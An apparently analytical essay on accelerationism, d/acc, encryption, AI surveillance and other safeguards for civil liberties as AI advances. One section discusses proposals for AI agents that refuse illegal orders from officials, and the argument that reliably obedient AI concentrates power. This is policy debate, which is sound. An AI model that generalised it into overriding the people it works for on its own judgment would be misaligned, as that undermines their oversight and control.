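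Current figures give this argument some support. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which probably matters more for seizing or resisting power.

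AI prices are also falling quickly. In September, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Prices for some tasks have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold within 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

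However, Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models. The leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, so an ordinary person is more than three months behind them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much more.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview about American moves to block Chinese AI. At one byte each, those parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as 88 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people would have to run such a model on a rented machine. They would have some protection because many companies can offer the same open model, so a customer cut off by one could switch to another, but a government can watch or regulate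 those companies.

Falling prices also do not make users more equal. Suppose a citizen spends $100 on AI and a government spends $1 billion. If the price falls 13-fold, each gets 13 times as much, and the government still has ten million times as much as the citizen. This gap matters less for uses that need only a small amount of AI, such as explaining a 300-page housing law to a tenant.

Faster AI progress could widen the gap between leaders and followers. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if improvement is faster than exponential, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If capability doubles every six months, a leader with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If the doubling time falls to one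 month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Accelerationists who want power to stay evenly spread therefore have a reason to worry about too much speed.

Universal access to AI would help people to organise, start businesses and protect themselves. But it would not make rulers need people's work again, so it would not resolve the worry of those who want political reform first.

### Who gains from delay

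Verdon suspects that fear of AI benefits the companies that already lead. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists it among the enemies of progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), along with monopolies and cartels. Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half.

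The American reaction to Kimi K3 is a good recent example. Huxiu reports that the model cost less than a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. Some politicians and closed laboratories wanted to block Chinese open models on security grounds, while more than 70 companies, not including Anthropic, signed a letter opposing a ban. An OpenAI strategy executive had reportedly advised that the government's best policy was to create a great deal of regulatory risk around such models, so that uncertainty would deter American businesses from using them. Zheng Ge, the legal scholar interviewed, concludes that talk of safety protects the high prices of closed models.

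If that account of the advice is accurate, it is strong evidence of a commercial motive but weaker evidence about whether the models are dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning. The 70 signatories also had a commercial interest, in cheap AI. A legislature can deal with much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small developers from costly rules.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues against control from above on more theoretical grounds. Officials work from simple models of a society too complex to predict, so a market in which many people try different things should find better uses for a new technology. The notes cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

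Applied to companies, the theorem implies that an industry's average growth rate rises faster when growth rates vary more between companies. Suppose half of an industry grows by 2% a year and half by 4%. The average is 3% and the variance is 1. If half does not grow and half grows by 6%, the average is still 3%, but the variance is 9. In both cases average growth rises over time because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the industry, but at first it rises nine times as fast in the second case.

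This process depends on failures that leave everyone else unharmed. A start-up can go bankrupt without destroying the market, but a permanent dictatorship would end the experiment. Steve Hsu, the physicist who interviewed Verdon for Manifold, suggested to him that critics would accept as much variance as possible if the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because suppressing extreme outcomes also suppresses breakthroughs. That seems too strong as a general claim, since aircraft makers have worked under strict safety rules for decades and flying has become safer and cheaper.

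Verdon has moved some way towards his critics. He told Hsu and his colleagues that he used to favour decentralisation without any central authority, but now thinks a balance is important. He would let a central authority make a few broad decisions, much as a central bank sets an interest rate. But he opposes every AI regulation currently on offer and thinks it best to have no regulation until people understand the technology better.

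### Staying ahead of the autocracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies must not fall behind in AI. He expects superintelligence to decide wars, much as better technology allowed the American-led coalition to rout Iraq in 1991. He also warns that a dictator who built it first could make his rule permanent, using AI to watch every citizen for signs of dissent and robot police that never disobey. Andreessen argues more briefly in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals.

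Aschenbrenner accepts most of what reform-first writers say about automated armies and the possibility of permanent dictatorship, but he concludes that AI development should not wait for political reform. In his view, a democracy that pauses development to repair its institutions may lose them to a country that kept developing AI.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one for giving everyone AI. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to guard their research far more closely, and he expects the American government to take charge of building superintelligence. Verdon warned on the Manifold podcast against this sort of merger between the state and the laboratories. He fears that each country would end up with a single supreme AI, and that competition between them could lead to large wars. The United States also cannot keep open-weight models from China, which now produces the best of them.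 At least at the frontier, an American accelerationist has to choose between spreading capability and keeping it from rivals.

Raschka's figures also suggest the American lead is short. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead, partly so that the United States could use some of that time to make its systems safe. A Chinese model that anyone can download is now about three months behind the best American companies offer, which leaves little time for safety work. The true lead may be longer, since American laboratories have unreleased models and better access to chips.

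Aschenbrenner would rather trust superintelligence to American constitutional government than to the head of a private company. But reform-first writers argue that the institutions of such a government, including courts and the military chain of command, depend on human cooperation. If they are right, a democracy could overtake every autocracy in AI and then become an autocracy itself. Rivalry with autocracies is therefore a good reason for a democracy to hurry, but not a reason to put off setting rules for an automated army until it has won.

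### What growth has done for freedom

In his manifesto, Andreessen argues mainly from the benefits of growth. Growth lets one group gain without another losing, while people in a stagnant economy fight over what there is. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine" and insists that "It serves us" (quoted in Metcalf, 2025, *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*). Some inventions have also expanded freedom more directly. The contraceptive pill, for example, gave women more control over when to have children.

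Research on income and democracy supports a modest version of this claim. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Whether wealth creates democracy is less clear. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, found that the link between the two disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

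However, this evidence comes mainly from economies that ran on human work. Growth from automated industry might do no more for political freedom than oil income has done in the Gulf monarchies.

The growth argument is more convincing about the harm of delay. Andreessen has called developing AI "a moral obligation", as Metcalf notes, and Verdon talks about longer lives, better medicine and fusion power. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. The tenth is invented, and some of the benefit might come from specialised medical AI that nobody wants to delay. Still, anyone who would hold AI back until governments reform needs an answer to this argument, especially since reform could take decades.

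### Whether anyone can steer

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that society cannot choose whether AI that fully replaces workers will arrive. They think that physics and economic incentives lead societies to develop much the same technologies in much the same order. They write that such AI will arrive because it will be far more useful than AI that only assists workers, and that people can either hasten it or wait for others to build it.

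Simultaneous inventions support part of this. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones even without one of them. But we can infer little from this about the laws that would govern their use, such as whether police needed a warrant to listen in.

The reform-first view also requires only that the order of events change. Suppose full automation is certain, but policy can delay it from 2032 to 2036. A country would then have four more years to decide who may command automated soldiers. Barnett and colleagues propose to hasten automation, which implies that people can influence its timing.

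Other replies question how fixed the path is. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can still develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit objects that humanity coordinates poorly now but may get better at it, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path. Neither reply shows that governments will manage this with AI, where the rewards for going first are unusually large.

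*Water Above the Ocean* agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like, but objects that Barnett and colleagues give only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, to the claim that a highly automated world will be good. This gap is serious because, if technology does determine politics, a technology that makes most people unnecessary to their rulers might well produce a society that ignores them. Determinism would then make reform futile, but it would hardly be a reason to develop the technology faster.

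Verdon's position is unclear. He told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress, but later in the same conversation he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He often talks about hyperstition, meaning a belief that helps to bring about what it describes, and accuses people who dwell on AI disasters of making them more likely. Perhaps he means that people can't stop progress but can influence how it happens, which is what most of the argument over civil liberties is about.

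### Verdon against Buterin

Verdon and Buterin debated these questions on a podcast from the crypto arm of a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm. a16z crypto released the episode on 25 March as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and a16z released it again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The publisher describes e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, whereas Buterin's d/acc, or defensive and decentralised acceleration, would accelerate carefully for fear of losing control.

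Buterin named two dangers of AI, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. One was that it would reach people who would use it to cause a catastrophe. The other, which worries him more, was permanent authoritarian control. He argued that dictatorships have always had weak points and escape routes, but that AI could watch everyone, predict what they would do and suppress dissent before it formed.

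Buterin would accept some delay to reduce these risks. Coinlive reports him saying that AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. If each year of delay led to 6 million deaths, as in the invented example above, four years would lead to 24 million. The delay would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe or a permanent tyranny enough to justify those deaths, and nobody has a good estimate of how much it would reduce it.

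A few months later, Verdon told Manifold that he thought America and China would both carry on in secret even if they agreed to a pause, because they would have too much to gain. He dislikes comparisons with nuclear weapons, which he considers purely destructive. Better AI, he says, can help people protect computer networks and public health from attacks that other AI makes possible. He also argues that enforcing a worldwide limit would require a world government with control over every computer.

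The debate also covered open hardware, meaning chips and devices whose designs anyone can inspect, and AI that runs on its user's own machine. An open model gives less protection when it runs on a computer that someone else controls. In the later interview, Verdon said he wanted everyone to eventually own a personal AI and the computer it runs on. Buterin also wants AI to be decentralised, so he and Verdon disagree mainly about speed.

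### Libertarians and Nick Land

Many accelerationists see themselves as defenders of liberty. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant". Nick Land starts from a similar view of capitalism but reaches very different politics. According to Metcalf, Land took the left's criticism of capitalism as an oppressive system and reversed its conclusion, urging people to submit to the system and speed it up. He later started the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that rejects democracy. Land's close intellectual ally, the blogger Curtis Yarvin, would hand the United States to a chief executive who ruled as a monarch. In both men's ideal state, residents would be more like customers than citizens, free to leave but not to vote.

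*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon calls himself "Landian" in that sense. This does not commit him to Land's politics, since many people think markets handle information better than government ministries do and still want elections.

The notes do share Land's interest in leaving as an alternative to voting. They describe with approval a future archipelago of "network states" with different systems of government, competing for members and capital. Such competition can protect people who are able to move, but only while states want more members. The central worry of the reform-first view is that automated states would not. Land's customers would be worse off than the members of a democratic network state, because they would have no vote to fall back on.

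The notes also express no particular allegiance to biological life, which is awkward for a movement that appeals to human freedom. In 2026 Verdon spoke more about humans and machines flourishing together, though he still accepted futures in which some machines exist entirely apart from people.

### After e/acc won

By 2026 e/acc had largely faded as a movement, and far fewer people used the label. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had both adopted it. Verdon told Manifold that "we won", at least for now, by balancing the pressure to over-regulate AI. He praised the Trump administration's approach, though he thought the trend might be reversing. He may overstate his part in this, since the administration disliked regulation in general and did not need e/acc to persuade it.

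Critics see the movement as a threat to democracy. Mike Brock argues in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that people who think technology follows a fixed path will regard public debate about it as futile. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, uses the term technofascism for a possible new form of capitalist power centred on large technology companies, and discusses Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel among its leading figures. In the interview with Huxiu, Zheng argues that effective altruists, like accelerationists, want a small elite to make decisions about technology without the delays of democratic consultation.

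Accelerationists can reply that they are trying to take power away from elites. Andreessen names authoritarianism and central planning as enemies in his manifesto, and Verdon wants citizens to own computing power so that no government can rule over them. The charge that accelerationists are anti-democratic fits Land and Yarvin well, since they openly reject democracy, but it fits Verdon less well. He describes his years of posting as a fight for public opinion, because opinion shapes policy, and persuasion is an ordinary part of democratic politics.

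Metcalf's criticism is more specific and harder to answer. In the early months of Trump's second term, with support from technology investors, the government brought AI into personnel and budget decisions and expanded its use of surveillance technology against visa holders and other immigrants, while civil rights protections weakened. This looks like the central control that e/acc's founders opposed. They predicted in their notes that even a "CCP-style panopticon" (surveillance like the Chinese Communist Party's) would fail to steer a society effectively.

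In his 2026 interview, Verdon discussed the administration's dispute with Anthropic but did not criticise the administration on these grounds. By his account, Anthropic had lost control of its own model when the government used it for warfare against the company's wishes. He concluded that Anthropic should not have concentrated so much capability in one place, though by his own principles he could just as easily have blamed the government.

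## The case for building safeguards while the technology advances

Accelerationists and their critics often argue about whether technology as a whole should move faster or slower. A third group of writers cares more about the order in which particular inventions and rules arrive. They want the ones that protect people to be in use before the ones that threaten them, without waiting for general political reform or slowing technology overall. Most of their proposals need the cooperation of somebody they would restrain, such as a leading AI company or a government, and this dependence is usually their main weakness.

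### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and fairly limited surveillance. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons.

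Suppose a dangerous tool is three years away and the defence against it is six years away, so people would be exposed for three years. Halving the speed of all research would lengthen the exposure to six years, and doubling the speed would shorten it to a year and a half. Bringing only the defence forward by three years would eliminate the exposure. The example doesn't account for what legislators might do with extra time, but it shows why someone might reject both slowing all research and speeding it all up.

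Choosing which technologies to develop first does not necessarily favour liberty. Bostrom was mainly concerned with human extinction and similar disasters, and he listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce. He also wanted superintelligence early, since it could help with other dangers. Someone who worries more about permanent dictatorship could accept his method and argue for delaying both.

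### Defence without a central protector

Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, wants technologies that make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority, a condition that rules out most surveillance. The "d" in his d/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive.

Buterin explains the combination by describing what happens when one part is missing. If AI spreads widely but defences stay weak, disaster is a constant risk, and somebody may pose as the public's protector and never step down. If a central authority runs the defences, it becomes a danger itself, and he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID spread through the air. If people give up on growth, they lose its benefits, and those who cheat get ahead.

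Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow basic precautions, and the disease dies out. Such safeguards could protect civil liberties. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that and 60% of infected people isolate before infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 1.2, the outbreak would grow, and the government would have a reasonable case for banning gatherings.

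Drago and Laine make a similar argument about AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect that an AI-related catastrophe would make people accept concentrations of power that are politically impossible today, so preventing one would remove an excuse for concentrating power.

Buterin's broader historical claim has less support. He told 80,000 Hours that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland and seafaring Britain, tend to become freer than places like the Mongolian steppe, where people must conquer or be conquered. Imperial Japan is a counterexample, since it was also an island power. Comments under *The technology of liberalism* suggest nearly the opposite explanation, that democracy spread because it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight, so rulers had to win over people who could hurt them. Orwell held roughly the same view of the musket. On this view, AI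 weapons are a problem because they favour whoever is already stronger.

Both explanations can be partly right, because defences can protect a country from invaders or rulers from their own people. Buterin recognises this, and prefers the Swiss model to that of medieval lords in their castles. But the word "defensive" does not settle who is being protected. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, asked the magazine Big Think, "Defensive of who, from what?" A government could present surveillance or censorship as defence. For civil liberties, a better test is probably whether a technology helps a weak person against a strong organisation more than it helps the organisation against that person.

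### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption passes that test fairly well. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a government with thousands of computers gains little advantage over a well-designed system on a cheap phone. This protects privacy and assembly, since people can plan a lawful march without giving the police a list of organisers.

Big Think describes two related technologies that d/acc would promote, zero-knowledge proofs and secure chips. A zero-knowledge proof lets people show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone signing an online petition could prove that they are a citizen and have not already signed, without revealing who they are. A secure chip can keep a phone's keys safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. AI that runs on its user's own machine offers a protection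 that encrypted messaging does not, because it need not send the user's questions anywhere. A person who asks a company's chatbot how to challenge an arrest leaves a record on the company's servers, which a court or a spy might obtain.

None of this stops a state from coercing the user. In Britain, someone who refuses a lawful demand for an encryption key can go to prison for two years, or five in a national security case. A less scrupulous government could beat the person until they unlocked the phone. It could also ban the software, or punish anyone who has it.

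Encryption still forces the state to deal with people one at a time. If 10 million people keep their messages unencrypted with one company, a single order could expose them all. If the messages were encrypted and the police had to spend one officer's working day on each person, exposing them all would occupy about 45,000 officers for a year. But targeting only the 1,000 leading organisers would take just 1,000 working days, and if machines did the work of the police, even the larger job might become feasible. The protection encryption offers therefore depends partly on the scarcity of police labour, which supporters of the reform-first view expect AI to end.

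These tools also need people to build and pay for them. Big Think quotes Buterin as saying that systems without central control frustrate many business models, so he wants public funding for them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the proposal depends on engineers choosing to build only technology that meets its criteria, and on their peers approving of them for it, perhaps long after everyone who now holds these views has died. Religions have kept up habits for that long, but incentives often reshape a culture. For example, a phone maker that could earn more by selling its customers' data would have a constant reason to abandon the criteria.

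Buterin describes a more urgent objection from the AI safety community, that speeding up good technologies might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. In response, he proposes holding people legally responsible for harm they cause with AI, starting with users, since they decide what the systems do. He prefers this to rules based on training costs, which become outdated quickly. California's proposed SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million.

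Liability would help someone whose employer or landlord misused AI against them, but it would do much less against a government. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their militaries from any safety law they pass.

Buterin's fallback is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. According to Big Think, large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. Requiring several bodies to agree guards against one of them abusing the system. But Buterin himself has warned 80,000 Hours that once the machinery for a global pause exists, many people will try to seize it for their own ends.

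### Giving everyone a slightly better assistant

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, addresses the balance of power more directly in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, which he published in August 2026 in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By democratising it, Dickens means giving many people their own AI. Putting a single AI under an elected government would be different, because a majority could use it to impose its wishes on everyone else. The plan is a loop:

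1. Give everyone a personal assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve the AI only slightly, so that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new version.
4. Repeat.

A developer that kept a new version of its AI for itself would risk a conflict it could not win against the rest of the world. If that risk deterred developers every time, nobody would ever be strong enough to take away everyone else's rights.

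A simple example gives some idea of what "slightly" means. Assume that, for a given model, a side's strength is proportional to its computing power. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's computing power and everyone else has 90%. If the developer's new model is *k* times as effective per unit of computing power, its strength is 10*k* against 90, so it overtakes everyone else once *k* is more than nine. For a developer with a share *s* of the world's computing power, *k* must be more than (1 − *s*)/*s*.

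| Developer's share of computing power | Effectiveness per unit at which it draws level with everyone else |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 50% | No advantage needed |

A developer could exceed the ninefold margin by withholding several versions in a row. If each version is three times as effective as the last, two secret versions would bring the developer level with everyone else, and a third would put it far ahead. Reaching a factor of nine in secret takes about 19 months if effectiveness doubles every six months, but only about three months if it doubles every month.

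The table also shows that distributing models is not enough if a few companies own most of the computers. On this arithmetic, companies with more than half of the world's computing power could outmatch everyone else, even without a better model, if they acted together and cut off their customers.

The strength of separate AIs may not add up linearly. A hundred beginners voting on chess moves would probably lose to a grandmaster, and a much smarter AI might similarly beat any number of weaker ones. The other 90% would also have to act together. If only a third of them resisted, the developer would need a model just over three times as effective. If defenders had an advantage, the developer would need a more effective model than it otherwise would.

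Dickens does not recommend the plan. He gives it perhaps a 1–10% chance of solving the problem that whoever builds the best AI may refuse to share it. He also doubts that it would help stop people from using their assistants to cause mass harm if attack turned out to be easier than defence. Developers could reduce that danger by testing each new version for harmful uses and delaying its release until defences were in place, but they would then have the new version to themselves for longer. Dickens also worries that many superintelligent systems with different goals might fight or threaten one another.

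Dickens would prefer an international treaty to pause the development of dangerous AI. In an earlier post, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, he points out that the best models need expensive supercomputers and that developers have strong reasons not to give them away. Gradual distribution would therefore have to be enforced. By his own account, it would be riskier than a pause and would need much the same enforcement, including a binding treaty, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated.

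### AI that refuses illegal orders

If a small group is likely to control the strongest AI anyway, another possible safeguard is to limit what the AI will do for that group. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues think this has become more practical because AI systems can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts. Lawyers used to assume that statutes would have to be translated into computer code.

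If an official told an AI agent to search an opposition party's emails without a warrant, an agent that merely follows instructions would do it, but a law-following agent would refuse, as a conscientious police officer might. Law-following agents would protect privacy and fair elections in this case. More generally, they would preserve the check that comes from officials' ability to refuse orders, and their refusals could also make a coup harder.

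Simon Friederich argues in *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) that AI which always tries to do what its operators want could in itself endanger liberal democracy. Many safety researchers are trying to make AI reliably obedient, and success could therefore concentrate power further. Friederich later added that a good outcome may require radically slowing AI development.

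Law-following AI would work only if developers trained it and legislatures barred agencies from using anything else. A government that intended to break the law would have little reason to pass that restriction, so the best time to pass it is before anyone knows which party would benefit from not having it. Even then, a ruler might secretly use another model, perhaps an open-weight one with its safeguards removed.

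The law itself may also be bad. An AI agent that obeys the law will carry out mass surveillance if the legislature has authorised it, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law before giving the order. Where the law is unclear, asking a court to interpret it takes time, while leaving the interpretation to the AI gives its developer some of the power of a judge.

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Dickens considers a stronger version, in which a superintelligent AI protects liberal democracy and refuses any order that violates civil liberties. Controllers who can alter the AI can remove these protections, but if nobody can alter it, nobody can correct a mistake in its design, and society might be unable to replace liberal democracy with something better. Dickens suggests laws that would make the training process public and open to audit. Requiring several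 independent bodies to approve any later change would ease this dilemma further, although a ruler might capture those bodies too.

### Keeping people useful for longer

Drago and Laine want to preserve rulers' need for people. Besides defences against catastrophe, they call for AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. For example, a small business could adapt a model to its local knowledge, and a worker could direct a team of AI systems. In the earlier example of the selfish ruler, such AI would keep labour output high enough that the ruler benefits from respecting people's rights.

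One proposal is to give each person, as AI improves, an AI trained closely on their judgement and tastes. The AI would earn money for them, and the government would tax their income. The proposal would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people remained the owners at the top of the economy.

These measures protect people's leverage to defend their rights more than they protect any particular right. Developers and investors would have to choose products that keep people involved, and governments would have to support those products, even where full automation was cheaper. That would be hard for a company whose rivals have cut their wage bill. Price could also be an obstacle. Drago and Laine worry that an AI worker costing $20,000 a year would be cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most people to use themselves.

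Drago and Laine hope this would give people at least a few years to acquire a share of the AI economy and organise politically, though they do not claim it would work for ever. In 2025 they calculated from the trend at the time that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80% of the time. Progress has since been much faster. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete half the time had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass a working month of about 170 hours within a year. Half the time is an easier standard than 80%, and software is easier to automate than much other work, but the time available looks considerably shorter than Drago and Laine expected.

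Their political remedies would have to last longer. They want campaign finance reform and stronger anti-corruption laws. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president with AI could otherwise act long before a judge ruled. They suggest a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs, or a public fund that owns shares in automated companies and pays citizens directly. Such a fund would not by itself stop a ruler from cutting off payments to people who protested.

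### Stronger institutions

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall proposes using AI to strengthen democracy. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean AI that helps people govern themselves better. An AI assistant might explain to voters how a 600-page budget would affect their town. Drago and Laine suggest similar tools, such as a system that tracks which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they wanted. Such tools would make the vote more effective and help citizens hold officials to account.

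Citizens would have to use such tools, and legislatures would have to publish the information and respond to what people learned. The companies that supply the assistants would also gain influence. If 60 million voters relied on one company's assistant, a slight slant that changed 1% of their votes would change 600,000 votes. Outside audits and competition between assistants would reduce this danger. Knowledge alone also does not give people power, and many citizens of dictatorships already know how their government mistreats them.

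In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think societies have more time to adapt than many AI forecasts suggest. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore urge institutional reform during the transition, and call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from shocks, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

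This kind of resilience could protect several checks at once if courts, legislatures and public agencies invested in it. The reassurance about timing is less convincing for civil liberties. An economy may take decades to absorb a technology because millions of organisations have to change how they work, but a ruler who wants to watch dissidents or replace a palace guard needs only one or two organisations to change.

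Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about existing institutions. They argue that markets and democracy, suitably updated, can cope with transformative AI and even the settlement of space. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw some harmful tendencies in early industry but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond. Property rights and contracts helped economies grow, democratic governments built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib do not think institutions will adapt automatically, and they accept that radical changes may be needed, for example to prevent someone from creating millions of AI voters.

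The comparison with Marx is a useful warning against assuming that society will not change. But the workers who won welfare states could strike, riot and refuse to fight, and the American government was stronger than Standard Oil. Reform-first writers fear that AI will remove both workers' leverage and the government's advantage over companies.

### Joining people to machines on equal terms

Some writers in the third camp see merging with machines as a possible safeguard. Buterin would build AI as a tool for now, then use brain–computer interfaces and other devices to connect it more closely to people, until the combination became superintelligent. People would then be part of the most powerful systems rather than powerless against them. Drago and Laine also want better brain–computer interfaces, preferably non-surgical ones, to help people keep up with AI. They acknowledge that governments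 might use these interfaces to read or even control minds, but expect privacy technology and good laws to make the benefits outweigh the dangers.

The sociologist James Hughes gave this approach a political basis in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He defended democratic transhumanism, the view that people should be free to improve their bodies and minds with technology, while democratic governments make the technology safe and available to everyone. He opposed both banning such improvements and leaving them to the market, where the rich might buy abilities that nobody else could afford. He also thought that rights should belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings, whether or not they are biologically ordinary humans.

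Hughes's proposal protects equal citizenship for people with and without enhancements. Legislatures would have to write that equality into law, and health systems would have to pay for the devices. The proposal could fail if the technology improved faster than public budgets, leaving the rich always several versions ahead. Public provision is also dangerous because a government that pays for everyone's implants can decide how they work. Equal access to implants would also give people little leverage if machines alone could do the same work for less.

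## Does AI surveillance strengthen governments against their citizens?

Chinese police have been buying facial-recognition software for more than a decade, so researchers can already test part of Drago and Laine's prediction that AI will let states detect nearly every threat early.

Fairly good evidence from China suggests that AI surveillance software helps police prevent unrest. Researchers know much less about democracies, where much depends on what the law lets officials do with the same tools.

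### The labour of watching

Until recently, governments had to hire people to watch their citizens. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers, for a population of some 16 million. Digital technology made records much cheaper to collect, but people still had to interpret them. A city could install 10,000 cameras but have only enough officers to watch a few dozen screens.

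AI removes much of this limit because it can read messages, match faces to names and rank millions of people by how suspicious they seem. Suppose 10 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day, or 20 billion words in all. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 167,000 readers. If an AI model cost 10 cents per million words, it could read everything for $2,000 a day. This price is hypothetical, but the exact figure hardly matters because AI costs are falling about 13-fold a year. The model might make more mistakes than attentive human readers, though perhaps no more than readers who are bored by the work.

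AI helps with some parts of surveillance more than others. Surveillance can involve collecting data, as a street camera does; identifying people by attaching names to the records; predicting behaviour, such as who is likely to join a protest; and using the information to enforce rules, perhaps by making an arrest or blocking a payment.

AI has probably changed identification the most. Prediction is harder because the people a government is looking for are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are organising protests. Software that recognises 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people listed would be organisers. A court that asked for evidence would reject nearly all of these cases, but a government willing to detain 100,000 innocent people could still use the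 list.

Something like this seems to have happened in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a police platform there that draws on cameras, medical records and phone data. According to the investigations it cites, the platform collects this information with advanced software but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. Poor predictions therefore protect people only where officials have to answer for their mistakes.

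Enforcement still takes officers, but it takes far fewer officers if they know where to go. In China, when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher officials) books a train ticket to Beijing, a computer system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) gives this example from a system that China began building before modern AI existed.

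### Facial recognition and unrest in China

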